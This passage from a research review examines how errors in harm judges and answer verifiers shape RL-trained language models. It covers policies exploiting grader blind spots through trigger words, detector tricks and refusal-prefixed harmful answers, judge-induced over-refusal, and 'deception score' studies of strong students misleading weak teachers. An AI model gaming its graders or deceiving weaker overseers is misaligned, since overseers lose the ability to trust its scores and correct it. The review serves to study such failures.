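If the program treats every uncertain response as harmful, at least 56% of the safe responses in WildGuardTest become false alarms. If it ignores them, it loses the training signal from nearly two thirds of the responses. Sending them to a second judge keeps the signal but adds that judge's errors. In a sample of 40 uncertain responses from the training runs, people labelled nine harmful. GPT-4o mini, the second judge in those runs, caught seven of the nine but flagged 58% of the harmless ones. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught eight and flagged 26%. A higher τ would probably lower these false-alarm rates, because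 many of the added responses would be ones Jev scores as very likely safe.

### Training against the judge

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. The pool of 12,000 prompts was 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general instructions.

On harmful prompts, the basic reward was 1 − p, so a response with a p of 0.02 earned 0.98. On all other prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal. The team compared this design with five variants:

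- A yes-or-no version gave a reward of 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- A gated version replaced Jev's score with GPT-4o mini's verdict when Jev was uncertain.
- Another version used GPT-4o mini's verdict for every response to a harmful prompt.
- A version with a helpfulness term added Jev's rating of helpfulness on the prompts that weren't harmful.
- The last version replaced Jev with WildGuard.

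Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, measured harm without affecting the reward. The main measure was *passed harm*, the share of all responses to harmful prompts that a measuring model labeled harmful but the training judge confidently passed. If passed harm rises, the policy is shifting toward harmful answers that the judge misses.

When Jev's probability was used as the reward, with or without the helpfulness term, passed harm fell in all 11 runs according to Qwen3Guard, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. According to gpt-oss-120b, it fell in 10 of the 11. In one Llama run, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all responses, and passed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Harm that Jev detected fell faster, so misses grew from 14% to 18% of harmful responses. In a second run, that share grew from 12.5% to 32%. A developer who tracked only this share would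 conclude that the policy was exploiting the judge, even though the amount of undetected harm was falling.

The table shows the Llama results, with the two runs of each design separated by a slash. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that models often refuse. For the win rate, gpt-oss-120b compared each model's answers to general instructions with the original model's answers.

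| Reward | Passed harm, early to late (Qwen3Guard) | HarmBench compliance | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev probability | 1.48% to 0.54% / 1.74% to 1.30% | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 23% / 34% |
| Jev probability with helpfulness | 1.25% to 0.47% / 1.43% to 0.47% | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59% / 53% |
| Jev yes-or-no | 2.41% to 3.93% / 2.00% to 3.74% | 16.3% / 16.7% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 28% / 34% |
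| Jev, uncertain cases to GPT-4o mini | 1.58% to 2.59% / 1.65% to 2.27% | 2.3% / 9.7% | 49.7% / 39.3% | 17% / 26% |
| GPT-4o mini only | 1.67% to 2.71% / 2.17% to 2.60% | 6.0% / 7.7% | 29.7% / 31.5% | 25% / 33% |
| WildGuard probability | 0.27% to 0.21% / 0.16% to 0.21% | 4.0% / 6.3% | 59.1% / 19.6% | 40% / 45% |

Small differences between designs mean little with only two runs each. One of the GPT-4o mini runs complied with 73% of the HarmBench requests at step 100 and 1.7% at step 200.

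### Why the yes-or-no reward did worse

The yes-or-no reward came from the same judge, yet passed harm rose significantly in both runs. HarmBench compliance still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have missed the increase in passed harm.

GRPO learns only from differences within a group of responses to one prompt. With the yes-or-no reward, all eight responses earned the same amount in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups, so those groups provided no training signal. With the probability reward, the figure was 70% to 75%. If p ranges from 0.01 to 0.06 within a group, the yes-or-no reward gives every response 1, while the probability reward gives between 0.94 and 0.99. GRPO then divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so even these small differences affect training. If missed harmful answers tend to have slightly higher probabilities than refusals,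 the probability reward still discourages them. This explanation is plausible, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it directly.

When measured with Qwen3Guard, the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where passed harm grew by 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two runs. When measured with the other model, the change on those prompts was not significant.

The two measuring models also gave different results for WildGuard. Passed harm barely changed when measured with Qwen3Guard, but it rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, when measured with gpt-oss-120b. Most of the responses that accounted for the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, as did some answers from the Safe RLHF models. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who used it alone would have seen no problem.

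### What people thought of the misses

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these responses, but Qwen3Guard had not. The final human label was harmful for only eight of the 60, so Qwen3Guard probably overstated passed harm. The audit included no responses from early in training, so it can't confirm that passed harm fell.

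The labels are uncertain. At least one annotator called 20 of the 60 responses harmful, but the two never agreed that a confidently passed response was harmful. Some of the judge's apparent misses may be responses on which people disagree.

Across the whole audit, the judge confidently passed ten responses whose final label was harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. On this small sample, sending more responses to a stronger judge would have removed few of the misses.

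### Keeping the policy helpful

With the probability reward alone, both models gave worse answers to general instructions. Adding the helpfulness term raised Llama's win rate against the original model to 59% and 53%, and its answers were shorter than the original's. Qwen's win rate rose from 17% and 20% to 44% and 47%, so it still did worse than the original.

The helpfulness term did not prevent over-refusal. Qwen originally refused 18% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. After training with the probability reward, it refused 48% in one run and 77% in the other. With the helpfulness term, it refused 70% and 27%. False alarms about harm can't have caused this directly, because the harm score applied only to prompts labelled harmful, and the reward penalised refusals on the others. The policy's shared weights are a more likely cause, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Lu and colleagues.

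### A gate and a multiplier

The offline results carry over most directly to constrained RLHF because they concern the judge rather than the training method. A cost model built from Jev would give a very low penalty to the same harmful responses, and a second judge would overlook many of them too. Constrained RLHF differs in how an error on one response affects the rest of training.

A gate decides about each response separately, so a confident miss gets through without changing the reward for any other response. Dai and colleagues limit the average cost, so a miss also lowers the average that sets λ. That average can still be correct if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose Jev passes 1,200 responses, gives each a harm probability of 0.025, and 30 are harmful. The estimated total harm is 1,200 × 0.025 = 30, which is correct. The 30 misses each understate harm by 0.975, or 29.25 in total,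 and the 1,170 safe responses together overstate it by the same amount. λ is then based on the correct average, but the missed responses still receive almost no penalty.

This is another reason to keep the probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. If the cost model rounds each of those scores to 0, nothing offsets the 30 misses anymore. On WildGuardTest, Jev's confident misses would lower the measured average by almost two percentage points.

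Training can upset the balance by changing which responses the policy gives. In the Llama run where misses grew to 32% of the remaining harm, harmful responses that the judge passed made up 1.3% of responses to harmful prompts. If a constrained run with a 5% budget ended with the same rate of passed harm, actual harm could be about 6.3%. At the 3.9% rate from one of the yes-or-no runs, it could be about 8.9%. Both figures rely on Qwen3Guard's measurements, which appear too high based on the human audit.

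The fall in passed harm is the result least likely to carry over to constrained RLHF, which rewards helpfulness on every prompt. Lee and colleagues gave no reward for helpfulness on harmful prompts. Their reward there was 1 − p, so a refusal with a p of 0.01 earned slightly more than a missed harmful answer with a p of 0.05. In constrained RLHF, if the harmful answer earns just one more point for helpfulness than the refusal, λ has to exceed 25 before the refusal scores higher. The multiplier λ also stops rising once the estimated average meets the budget, whereas a reward of 1 − p always favours a lower p.

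A multiplier also spreads the effect of false alarms further. Suppose a fifth of the responses are uncertain but harmless, and a second judge flags 58% of them, adding almost 12 percentage points to the average cost. With a budget of 5%, λ would keep rising even if every response were safe, and the larger penalty would apply on every topic.

How much one miss can offset also depends on the scale of the costs. A probability can't fall below zero, but the Beaver cost model gives negative scores to responses it classifies as safe. A miss scored at −10 can therefore offset a harmful response correctly scored at 5, and the pair still meets a budget of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* counts only costs above zero, so the miss can't offset the other response. The policy then receives a penalty for the harm that the cost model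 detects, but still none for the miss.

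## Which grading errors a trained model picks up

Lee and colleagues could only estimate how much harm Jev passed during training, because other models did most of the measuring and people disagreed about many of the responses. Arithmetic, programming and trivia questions are easier to study because researchers can check the answers. They can add a chosen error to a correct grader, train a model against it and see what the model learned.

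Many of these experiments use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a checker, or *verifier*, typically gives a reward of 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to one that fails. This literature calls a bad answer that the verifier passes a "false positive" and a good answer that it rejects a "false negative". Less confusing names are "wrong pass", which corresponds to a cost model's miss, and "wrong rejection", which corresponds to a false alarm.

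### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is good or bad. Suppose a verifier passes a share a of the bad answers and rejects a share b of the good ones. A bad answer then earns a on average and a good one earns 1 − b, so the gap between them is

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

With both error rates at 20%, J is 0.6. Good answers still earn more, so training moves in the right direction but with a weaker signal. At J = 0 the rewards contain no information, and below zero they favour bad answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that random errors mostly delay learning. In one experiment it cites, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the verifier gave the opposite reward on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed at a 30%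 error rate, and under a fixed training budget random errors can also lower the final score.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short Python programs. Each problem had three tests, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and GRPO compared them with one another. The team flipped test results at random during training, then used accurate test results to score the model on 90 other problems.

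In the main experiment, each flip reversed the results of all 16 programs at once. With error rates up to 20%, the average reward late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without errors, although the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points. The best reward during training was 0.900 without errors, 0.817 at a 40% error rate and 0.599 at 50%.

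Flipping the results of individual programs did more damage than flipping whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best reward was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips. Reversing a whole group gives GRPO one bad comparison, which correct comparisons at other times outweigh, while flipping single programs scrambles the ranking inside many groups. Most of these experiments used only one or two runs per setting, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

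Plesner and colleagues also trained models with 25 combinations of error rates for wrong passes and wrong rejections. The best reward was 0.892 with both rates at 5% and 0.781 with both at 50%. The results don't consistently show which kind of error is worse. With wrong passes at 50% and wrong rejections at 5%, the best reward was 0.878, lower than the 0.896 with the rates swapped. But with wrong passes at 50% and wrong rejections at 15%, it was 0.886, higher than the 0.860 with those rates swapped.

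The team warns against drawing conclusions from such differences. Every setting used the same single random seed, and the design can't separate the two kinds of error. For each group of 16 programs, there was one chance that all passing tests would be marked as failed and a separate chance that all failing tests would be marked as passed. If only one of these errors occurred, all 16 programs earned the same reward, which gave GRPO no information about which were better. If both occurred, the comparison was reversed. Swapping the two error rates leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged.

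The program always subtracted 0.25 for a response with no code block, whatever happened to the test results, so the model could still learn the required format. The 0.781 is therefore also not evidence that a model can learn to write code from uninformative rewards.

A different experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review did find that the two errors had different effects. At J = 0.3, a model trained to write code scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong passes, compared with 20.8 without errors. But both kinds of error were random. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so their grid doesn't cover blind spots, where the verifier makes the same mistake every time.

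### Errors that a policy can trigger

A *systematic* error depends on some property of the question or answer, such as a word or a format. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that property, which changes the error rate during training.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals. In some runs, the verifier also passed any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and mostly went on to calculate correctly, but its accuracy levelled off below that of a run with an error-free verifier. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code instead of calculating, invented an output, and ended with accuracy near zero.

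Both words earned full reward, so the team looked at what else the answers containing them had in common. For a trigger t, let S_t be the set of sampled answers that contain it, and let A\*(y) be how far answer y scores above or below the others in its group according to a correct verifier. The *conditional advantage* is the average over those answers:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t} A^*(y)$$

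A trigger's value is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear, because correct answers without them received more reward.

The initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. In one experiment, the verifier passed wrong answers that were close to the correct number on either side, and accuracy reached a plateau. When the verifier passed wrong answers on only one side of the correct number, it made fewer errors at the start, but the result was worse. The one-sided reward probably pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

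Wrong rejections were much less harmful in this setting. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Because the verifier could accept answers in these forms, both models still learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects everything in a domain, the policy gets no useful signal there.

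Gupta and Joshi found the same division across the studies they reviewed. Wrong passes that a policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. In one case, the judge accepted responses that only looked like the start of an argument, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". But wrong passes can be almost harmless if the policy doesn't exploit them. In one study, incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on new problems barely changed.

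This evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Some Qwen models had probably been trained on the benchmark problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in a widely used set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the problems. The review also excluded most work on learned preference models, which include cost models.

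One of Plesner and colleagues' experiments is closer to a weak cost model. They replaced the real tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, half the size of the policy, the true reward peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.871. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs they saw, but more of the smaller judge's passes were wrong. Each judge was used in only one run and scored a different policy's programs, so the experiment doesn't establish which errors caused the gap.

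### How rejected answers become refusals

Unlike these policies, the ones Yue and Vance (2026) trained in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* could decline to answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and always 0.5 for "I don't know". The grader was an answer key in some runs and a language model in others. The language model saw only the question and the proposed answer, and returned the probability that the answer was right. They completed 814 runs, each with 750 training questions from one of three datasets, and tested the trained models on new questions.

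With a cutoff of 50%, the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted so many wrong answers that the policies hardly ever said "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the cutoff until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. For Llama this took a cutoff of about 98%, so the program rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because the judge gave it only a 96% chance of being correct.

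Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered twelve correctly, but at this cutoff the judge rejected eleven of those answers. Yue and Vance then asked about former states that had not appeared in training. Llama had known 187 of these capitals before training. After training with the judge, it refused to give 98% of them, but only 1% of the present-day capitals it had known. After training with the answer key instead, it refused 2% of the former-state capitals.

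To find out whether the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its rejections and changed only those twelve entries. In one version, the list accepted as many answers as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of questions about new former-state capitals when the list accepted all twelve training answers, and 90% when it rejected them. It said "I don't know" to 8% of ordinary test questions in the first case and 6% in the second, so the change was not apparent from its overall refusal rate.

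They also tried stricter lists, which all rejected correct answers to about the same number of training questions. Only the choice of questions differed:

| Correct answers that the list rejects | Former-state answers among them (of 12) | Qwen refuses: former / present-day capitals | Llama refuses: former / present-day capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole kinds of question, none about capitals | 0 | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
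| Copied from a judge, with all twelve accepted | 0 | 15% / 1% | 31% / 1% |
| The same, with four of the twelve rejected | 4 | 41% / 2% | 85% / 5% |
| The same, with eight rejected | 8 | 81% / 6% | 91% / 2% |
| The same, with all twelve rejected | 12 | 76% / 2% | 97% / 1% |
| Chosen arbitrarily | 7 or 8 | 32% / 4% | 95% / 60% |

The arbitrary rejections in the last row made Llama refuse most questions about capitals, whether or not the state still exists, rather than only those about former states.

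Yue and Vance explain the difference by the information a policy has when it gets a new question. Without the grader, the policy can use only its own confidence and what it learned about questions of that kind. It can recognise that a question is about a former state but not that it belongs to an arbitrary list, so it can only memorise the grader's verdicts on the listed questions one at a time.

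How much an error carried over to new questions depended on whether the policy could recognise a pattern in it. The ratio of an error's effect on new questions to its effect on the training questions was −0.05 for arbitrary rejections, 0.26 for rejections copied from a judge, and about 0.8 for rejections that covered most answers in certain kinds of question. When the grader passed wrong answers, the ratio was 0.01 if the answers were an arbitrary set and 0.67 if it passed them for being long.

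Trained policies also learned little from correct verdicts about single answers. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained one, which answered every question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least. Policies trained with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, did about as well as this vote. The grader's knowledge added roughly one corrected answer in a hundred.

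The trained policy's refusal rates were often more extreme than its judge's rejection rates. One judge, OLMo-2, would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about new former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama model trained with it refused 89% and 5% of these questions, respectively. The reward explains part of this, since answering a kind of question earns more than refusing only if the judge accepts more than half of the answers. OLMo-2's 54% acceptance rate for present-day states therefore favours answering all such questions, and its 16% rate for former states favours refusing them all. But Llama refused to give most former-state capitals even when the list rejected only four of the twelve, and a rule based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges.

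Training had not erased the answers. When Yue and Vance prevented Llama from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused to answer about after training with the strict judges. The refusals were also hard to detect from the total number of known answers withheld. Policies trained with a strict judge withheld 25.5 per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often.

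### Ensembles and juries

If one grader has a blind spot, it seems sensible to use several. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgment. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. The last two methods practically eliminated over-optimisation when used to pick the best of many sampled responses, and improved the final score by up to about 70%. With reinforcement learning, preventing over-optimisation also required a small KL penalty.

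*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models pretrained with different seeds made a better ensemble than models that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. But even in the better ensembles, the models shared some errors, and the policies exploited them. For example, assistants overused formulaic answers because every model in the ensemble gave such answers high scores.

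A short calculation shows why averaging helps with some errors only. Suppose k models make errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two models is ρ. The variance of their average error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the first stays the same. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and ten models cut the variance to a tenth. If they are identical, ρ is 1 and adding models does not reduce the variance. Dividing σ² by the ensemble's variance gives the number of independent models that would have the same variance, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

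*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for nine independent judges. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the predicted accuracy, even with access to the correct answers. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias at all, because if every model scores a topic 0.2 too high, their average is also 0.2 too high.

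Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no test of combined judges in RLVR. Yue and Vance supplied one in November, using a jury of five language models that accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The jury classified answers better than its members did. But at the 35% acceptance rate it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and the trained policies refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about new former-state capitals that they had known. The majority vote couldn't correct the wrong rejections because too many judges rejected the same answers. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with it.

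Taking the highest cost is the cost-model equivalent of taking the lowest reward. It reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose five cost models each miss 20% of harmful answers and flag 5% of safe ones, all independently. Using the highest of their scores would miss only 0.03% of harmful answers but flag 23% of safe ones. Real safety judges share many of their misses, as Llama-Guard-3 did with Jev, so misses would fall much less than this, while false alarms could still add up.

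### From answer checking to harm scoring

The finding that random errors mostly delay learning depends on what else the policy can do. In Yue and Vance's task, suppose the policy answers a question correctly 80% of the time, and the grader randomly rejects 40% of correct answers and passes no wrong ones. Answering then earns 0.48 on average, slightly less than saying "I don't know", so training favors abstaining. Without the option to abstain, the policy would still learn to prefer correct answers, because they earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones earn nothing.

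The same thing happened in practice when the errors came from the answer key. On one of the three datasets, 37% to 39% of correct answers were marked wrong because their wording didn't match the reference, and these errors were spread across all kinds of question. After training, Llama refused 70% of new questions, and four of the six Qwen runs produced a model that answered "I don't know" to everything.

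In constrained RLHF the model can always refuse, and refusals usually get a low cost score. In the idealised solution to the drain-cleaner example, a cost model that randomly gave a tenth of the careful answers a cost of 1 would raise refusals from 26% to 50%, the same as one that scored every careful answer 0.1. Random misses would have a milder effect. If the cost model randomly scored a fifth of the harmful answers 0, λ would adjust until 6.25% of answers were harmful, instead of the 5% the budget allows. So random false alarms may do more damage in constrained RLHF than random wrong rejections do in mathematics, while misses should be most dangerous when they follow a pattern.

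Yue and Vance's results also suggest which of a cost model's errors will spread across topics. If the cost model fails to flag one wrong dose of one drug, the policy may learn that answer and little else. But if it fails to flag harmful answers whenever they open with a refusal, the policy can learn to give harmful answers in that form on every topic.

It is less clear that harm judges reject safe answers by topic. To test this, Yue and Vance had two untrained models respond to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories. Two judges then scored the responses. They rejected harmless answers at similar rates in every category, with none more than ten percentage points above the median, so Yue and Vance had no pattern to test and did not go on to train a model. Pandit and colleagues suspected that the Safe RLHF cost model was over-sensitive to alarming words, which would be a pattern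 that a policy could recognise.

How strictly the judge grades may matter as much as which judge is used. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader did not stop answering questions about any of the capitals, but Sonnet 5.5 also graded far more leniently than the 35% cutoff allowed. Policies trained with a smaller judge that could see the correct answer did not stop answering at that judge's normal cutoff either, but at the 35% cutoff they also refused questions about many former-state capitals. A tight harm budget might have a similar effect by raising λ until small differences in cost outweigh helpfulness.

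Yue and Vance recommend that developers score the answers the policy already gives consistently before training, count the rejections by kind of question, and count refusals the same way after training. A developer could do this with a cost model, but would need to know which answers are safe, and people disagree about that far more than about capitals. Labels can also hide rejections caused by the labelling rule, as with the strict rule in Pandit and colleagues' audit. Whether the resulting refusals count as over-refusal depends on whether one accepts the rule.

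## Strong students trained on a weaker model's harm labels

The main judge in Yue and Vance's experiments was about as large as the policies it graded. If a developer keeps one cost model while training increasingly capable policies, the capability gap between them will widen, and the cost model's blind spots may become easier to exploit.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied such gaps in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* by having small language models label harm for larger ones. When the larger models also had a second, conflicting goal, many of the resulting mistakes were in cases that the larger model could judge but the smaller one could not. The share of these mistakes grew with the difference in ability. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that a larger policy exploited its reward model no more than a smaller one did. The two experiments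 measured different things, and neither had a harm budget.

### Small teachers and larger students

Yang and colleagues adapted a design by Burns and colleagues in which a small teacher model learns from correct labels, then labels new data to train a larger student model. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher, probably because it already encodes much of the relevant knowledge.

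The data were pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response marked as less harmful. Yang and colleagues made three sets of 4,000 pairs. They trained the teacher on the first set, used it to relabel the second, trained the student on those new labels, and tested both models on the third.

In the first task, the student learned to score responses, as a cost model does. Let y_h be the more harmful response and y_l the other. A model's confidence in the correct ranking is

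$$M(x)=\sigma\big(\hat c(x,y_h)-\hat c(x,y_l)\big)$$

The student trained on the teacher's confidence as a soft label, so when the teacher ranked a pair correctly with 60% confidence, the student's target for that pair was also 60%.

Yang and colleagues added the second goal in two ways. In the *explicit conflict*, an extra loss with a weight of 0.5 pushed the student further in the wrong direction whenever it ranked a pair wrongly during training. In the *implicit conflict*, the student also learned from 4,000 correctly labelled pairs about helpfulness, a setup closer to ordinary RLHF. A reference student learned only from the teacher's harm labels.

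The models for this task were the four sizes of GPT-2 and two OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. In a second task, the student was a language model trained directly on the pairs of responses, mainly with a method called SimPO, and the teacher provided only its choice between the two responses. A model's confidence depended on how much higher a per-token probability it assigned to the safer response than to the other one. The second task also included Mistral-7B and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

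### The deception score

Yang and colleagues classified each test pair as known or unknown to the teacher and to the student, using versions of both models trained on correct labels. A pair is "known" to a model if the model's confidence in the correct ranking is at least 0.75. A pair is therefore unknown to a teacher with a confidence of 0.70, and also to one that is confidently wrong at 0.10.

Each test pair falls into one of four regions, depending on whether only the teacher, only the student, both or neither know the answer. The second goal causes a new mistake when the reference student ranks a pair correctly but the student trained on both goals does not. Yang and colleagues argue that such mistakes should appear first where neither model knows the answer, and last where only the student knows it, because the teacher can't detect them there.

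The *deception score* is the share of new mistakes that fall in that last region:

$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{\#\{x:\,M_{\text{ref}}\ge 0.5,\;M_{\text{both}}<0.5,\;M_{\text{student}}\ge 0.75>M_{\text{teacher}}\}}{\#\{x:\,M_{\text{ref}}\ge 0.5,\;M_{\text{both}}<0.5\}}$$

M_ref and M_both are the confidences of the reference student and of the student with both goals. The other two belong to the versions trained on correct labels. Here is an example with invented counts for two students of the same teacher:

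| Who knows the pair | New mistakes, smaller student | New mistakes, larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 15 |
| Only the teacher | 60 | 10 |
| Both | 50 | 25 |
| Only the student | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 250 | 100 |
| Deception score | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The score measures where mistakes fall but not how much harm they add. The larger student's score is two and a half times as high, even though it makes fewer new mistakes overall and the same number in the last region.

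### Scores rose with the gap

In the scoring task, all the deception scores were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. The score rose as the student became more capable and fell as the teacher improved, with the other model held fixed. The pattern was the same in the second task and at confidence thresholds from 0.70 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues compared Llama-3 with Llama-3.1 at 8 billion parameters and concluded that ability matters more than size. Halving the weight of the explicit conflict lowered the scores.

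If the student learns from the teacher's errors where the teacher is weak, removing those errors should help. The team therefore kept only the pairs that the teacher had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.75, and reduced the helpfulness data to match, but the scores did not improve. In the scoring task, giving less weight to labels the teacher was unsure of also had little effect.

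Adding an intermediate model helped somewhat. The weak teacher trained a mid-sized model, which then labelled the data for Mistral-7B. Mistral was more accurate than when the weak teacher trained it directly, and its deception scores were consistently lower, though still well above zero. The same approach with cost models would be to use the old cost model to train a larger one before training the policy. That might recover some knowledge the old model lacks, but the larger one could still inherit the old model's errors.

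### Does the score measure deception?

Yang and colleagues consider two reasons for the rise. One is that a more capable student knows more pairs that its teacher doesn't, so more mistakes would fall among those pairs by chance. The other is that more capable students might be more inclined to deceive. With the largest GPT-2 as teacher, the deception score grew faster than this set of pairs did, and the team concluded that the second reason was probably the main one. But the score can also rise because the student makes fewer mistakes on other pairs, as the invented counts show.

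One of their own examples suggests a simpler explanation. A user asks how to steal electricity. One response lists methods and the other suggests assistance programmes. The four models had these confidences in the correct ranking:

| Model | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.43 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 0.99 |
| Reference student, trained on the teacher's labels | 0.53 |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels and helpfulness data | 0.30 |

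This counts as a pair that the student knows, but the 0.99 comes from a separate copy trained on correct labels. The student trained on the teacher's labels was barely right, and a small change in training could have made it wrong. Where a teacher is unsure, its labels will leave many of its student's answers close to 0.5. New mistakes would then be concentrated among the pairs the teacher doesn't know, even if the student had no representation of the limits of the teacher's knowledge.

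The explicit conflict probably strengthens this effect, because its extra loss applies only where the student is already wrong, which will often be where the teacher's labels are poor. The failure of the filtering experiment is also consistent with this effect. Removing the teacher's uncertain labels leaves the student with no harm labels for those cases, so its answers there may stay just as fragile. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the student might use the missing kinds of example to infer where the teacher is weak.

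Training the reference student twice with different random seeds would help decide between these explanations. Some pairs would change from right to wrong between the two runs, and the deception score for those changes would be a baseline. If this baseline were as high as the score with a second goal, we would not need to assume that the student was trading off one goal against the other. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the cost.

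They also computed a score without a second goal by comparing students trained on the teacher's labels with students trained on correct ones. This score also rose with the gap, but they acknowledge that the rise may only reflect how many of the teacher's labels were wrong in that region.

The finding matters for cost models whatever its cause, because a cost model as weak as the teacher can't reliably detect mistakes in the region covered by the student's knowledge but not the teacher's. A multiplier based on that cost model's scores might therefore not respond to them. The study provides little evidence about refusals, however, because the students in both tasks judged pairs of existing responses. The results don't include how often a student would refuse a safe request or write a harmful answer.

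The students were also trained *offline*, on a fixed set of responses, whereas the policy in constrained RLHF keeps generating new ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) points out that the reward model must then score text that may be unlike anything in its training data. Offline training could therefore understate the danger, because a student can't produce a new kind of answer during training that the teacher then mislabels. It could also overstate the danger, because it has no penalty that rises when harm the teacher detects becomes more common.

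### Students trained by reinforcement learning

A follow-up, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), included students that do write their own responses during training. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model labelled harm for an 8-billion-parameter one. Both teacher and student learned either by imitating preferred responses or by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

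Their measure is the share of the student's errors where the student was confidently wrong (below 0.25) and the teacher was unsure (between 0.25 and 0.75). Unlike the deception score, it involves no second goal and no check that the student could have known the answer.

| Dataset | How the teacher learned | Student that imitated | Student trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | 0.2% | 1.9% |
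| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 7.3% |

In all four comparisons, reinforcement learning produced a larger share of confident errors where the teacher was unsure. We would expect this if online training pushes a policy further into areas its judge can't assess.

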